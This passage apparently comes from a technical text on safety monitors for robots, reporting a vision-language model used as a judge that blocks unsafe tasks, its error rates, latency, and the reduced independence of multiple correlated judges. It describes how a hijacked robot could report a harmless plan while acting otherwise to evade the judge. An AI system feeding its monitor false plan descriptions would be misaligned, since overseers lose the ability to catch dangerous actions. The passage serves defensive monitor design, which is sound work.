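People can turn some questions of meaning into measurements in advance. The warehouse could put a radio tag on every container of acid and fit the rover with a protected tag reader. The monitor could then stop the rover from entering the canteen with a tagged container on board, if it also had a trustworthy position reading. This works in a warehouse where staff control what comes in, but the monitor would still miss acid in an untagged flask. In a private home, hardly anything would have a tag.

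### A second learned model as judge

For the remaining hazards, a builder could use a second learned model to check whether an action is dangerous. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-32B, which interprets images and text. The model received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and could replace the robot's action with a command to hold still.

| Hazard | Unsafe tasks blocked | Safe tasks blocked by mistake |
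|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The judge is useful because a range sensor could not have made most of these distinctions. But it approved every unsafe property task, such as throwing away valuables. It also took about three seconds per answer, and the warehouse rover, moving at 2 metres per second, would travel 6 metres in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore queried it at the start of a task and then about every 20 control steps.

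The judge is much less independent than a separate sensor. If it uses the robot's own camera, it shares that camera's blind spots. A 32-billion-parameter model also won't fit on the rover's small protected processor, so it has to run on a larger computer that is harder to secure.

The judge also depends heavily on its text input. When Chen and colleagues removed the text, it caught only 24% of the unsafe tasks. It still caught 92% without the image, although it blocked more safe tasks. A hijacked robot might receive a harmless instruction and report a harmless plan while its arm did something else. The judge would probably miss this unless it got the description from a source the attacker couldn't change.

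Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they compare pairs of text answers. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

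By this measure, ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* studied text, so the figures may differ for robots.

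Other work on language models supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge. However, Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations between the most capable models and smaller ones, so a builder who wants two judges should probably measure how many errors the candidates share before choosing.

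On the rover, the judge should be able to refuse a task but not to release the brake. It could review each delivery before the rover sets off, when a three-second delay does no harm, and the range monitor would still control every metre of the trip. If the judge made mistakes at the average rates in the table, it would wrongly stop about 20 of 200 harmless deliveries a day, which a person would then have to review. It would also let about a quarter of the dangerous deliveries go ahead.
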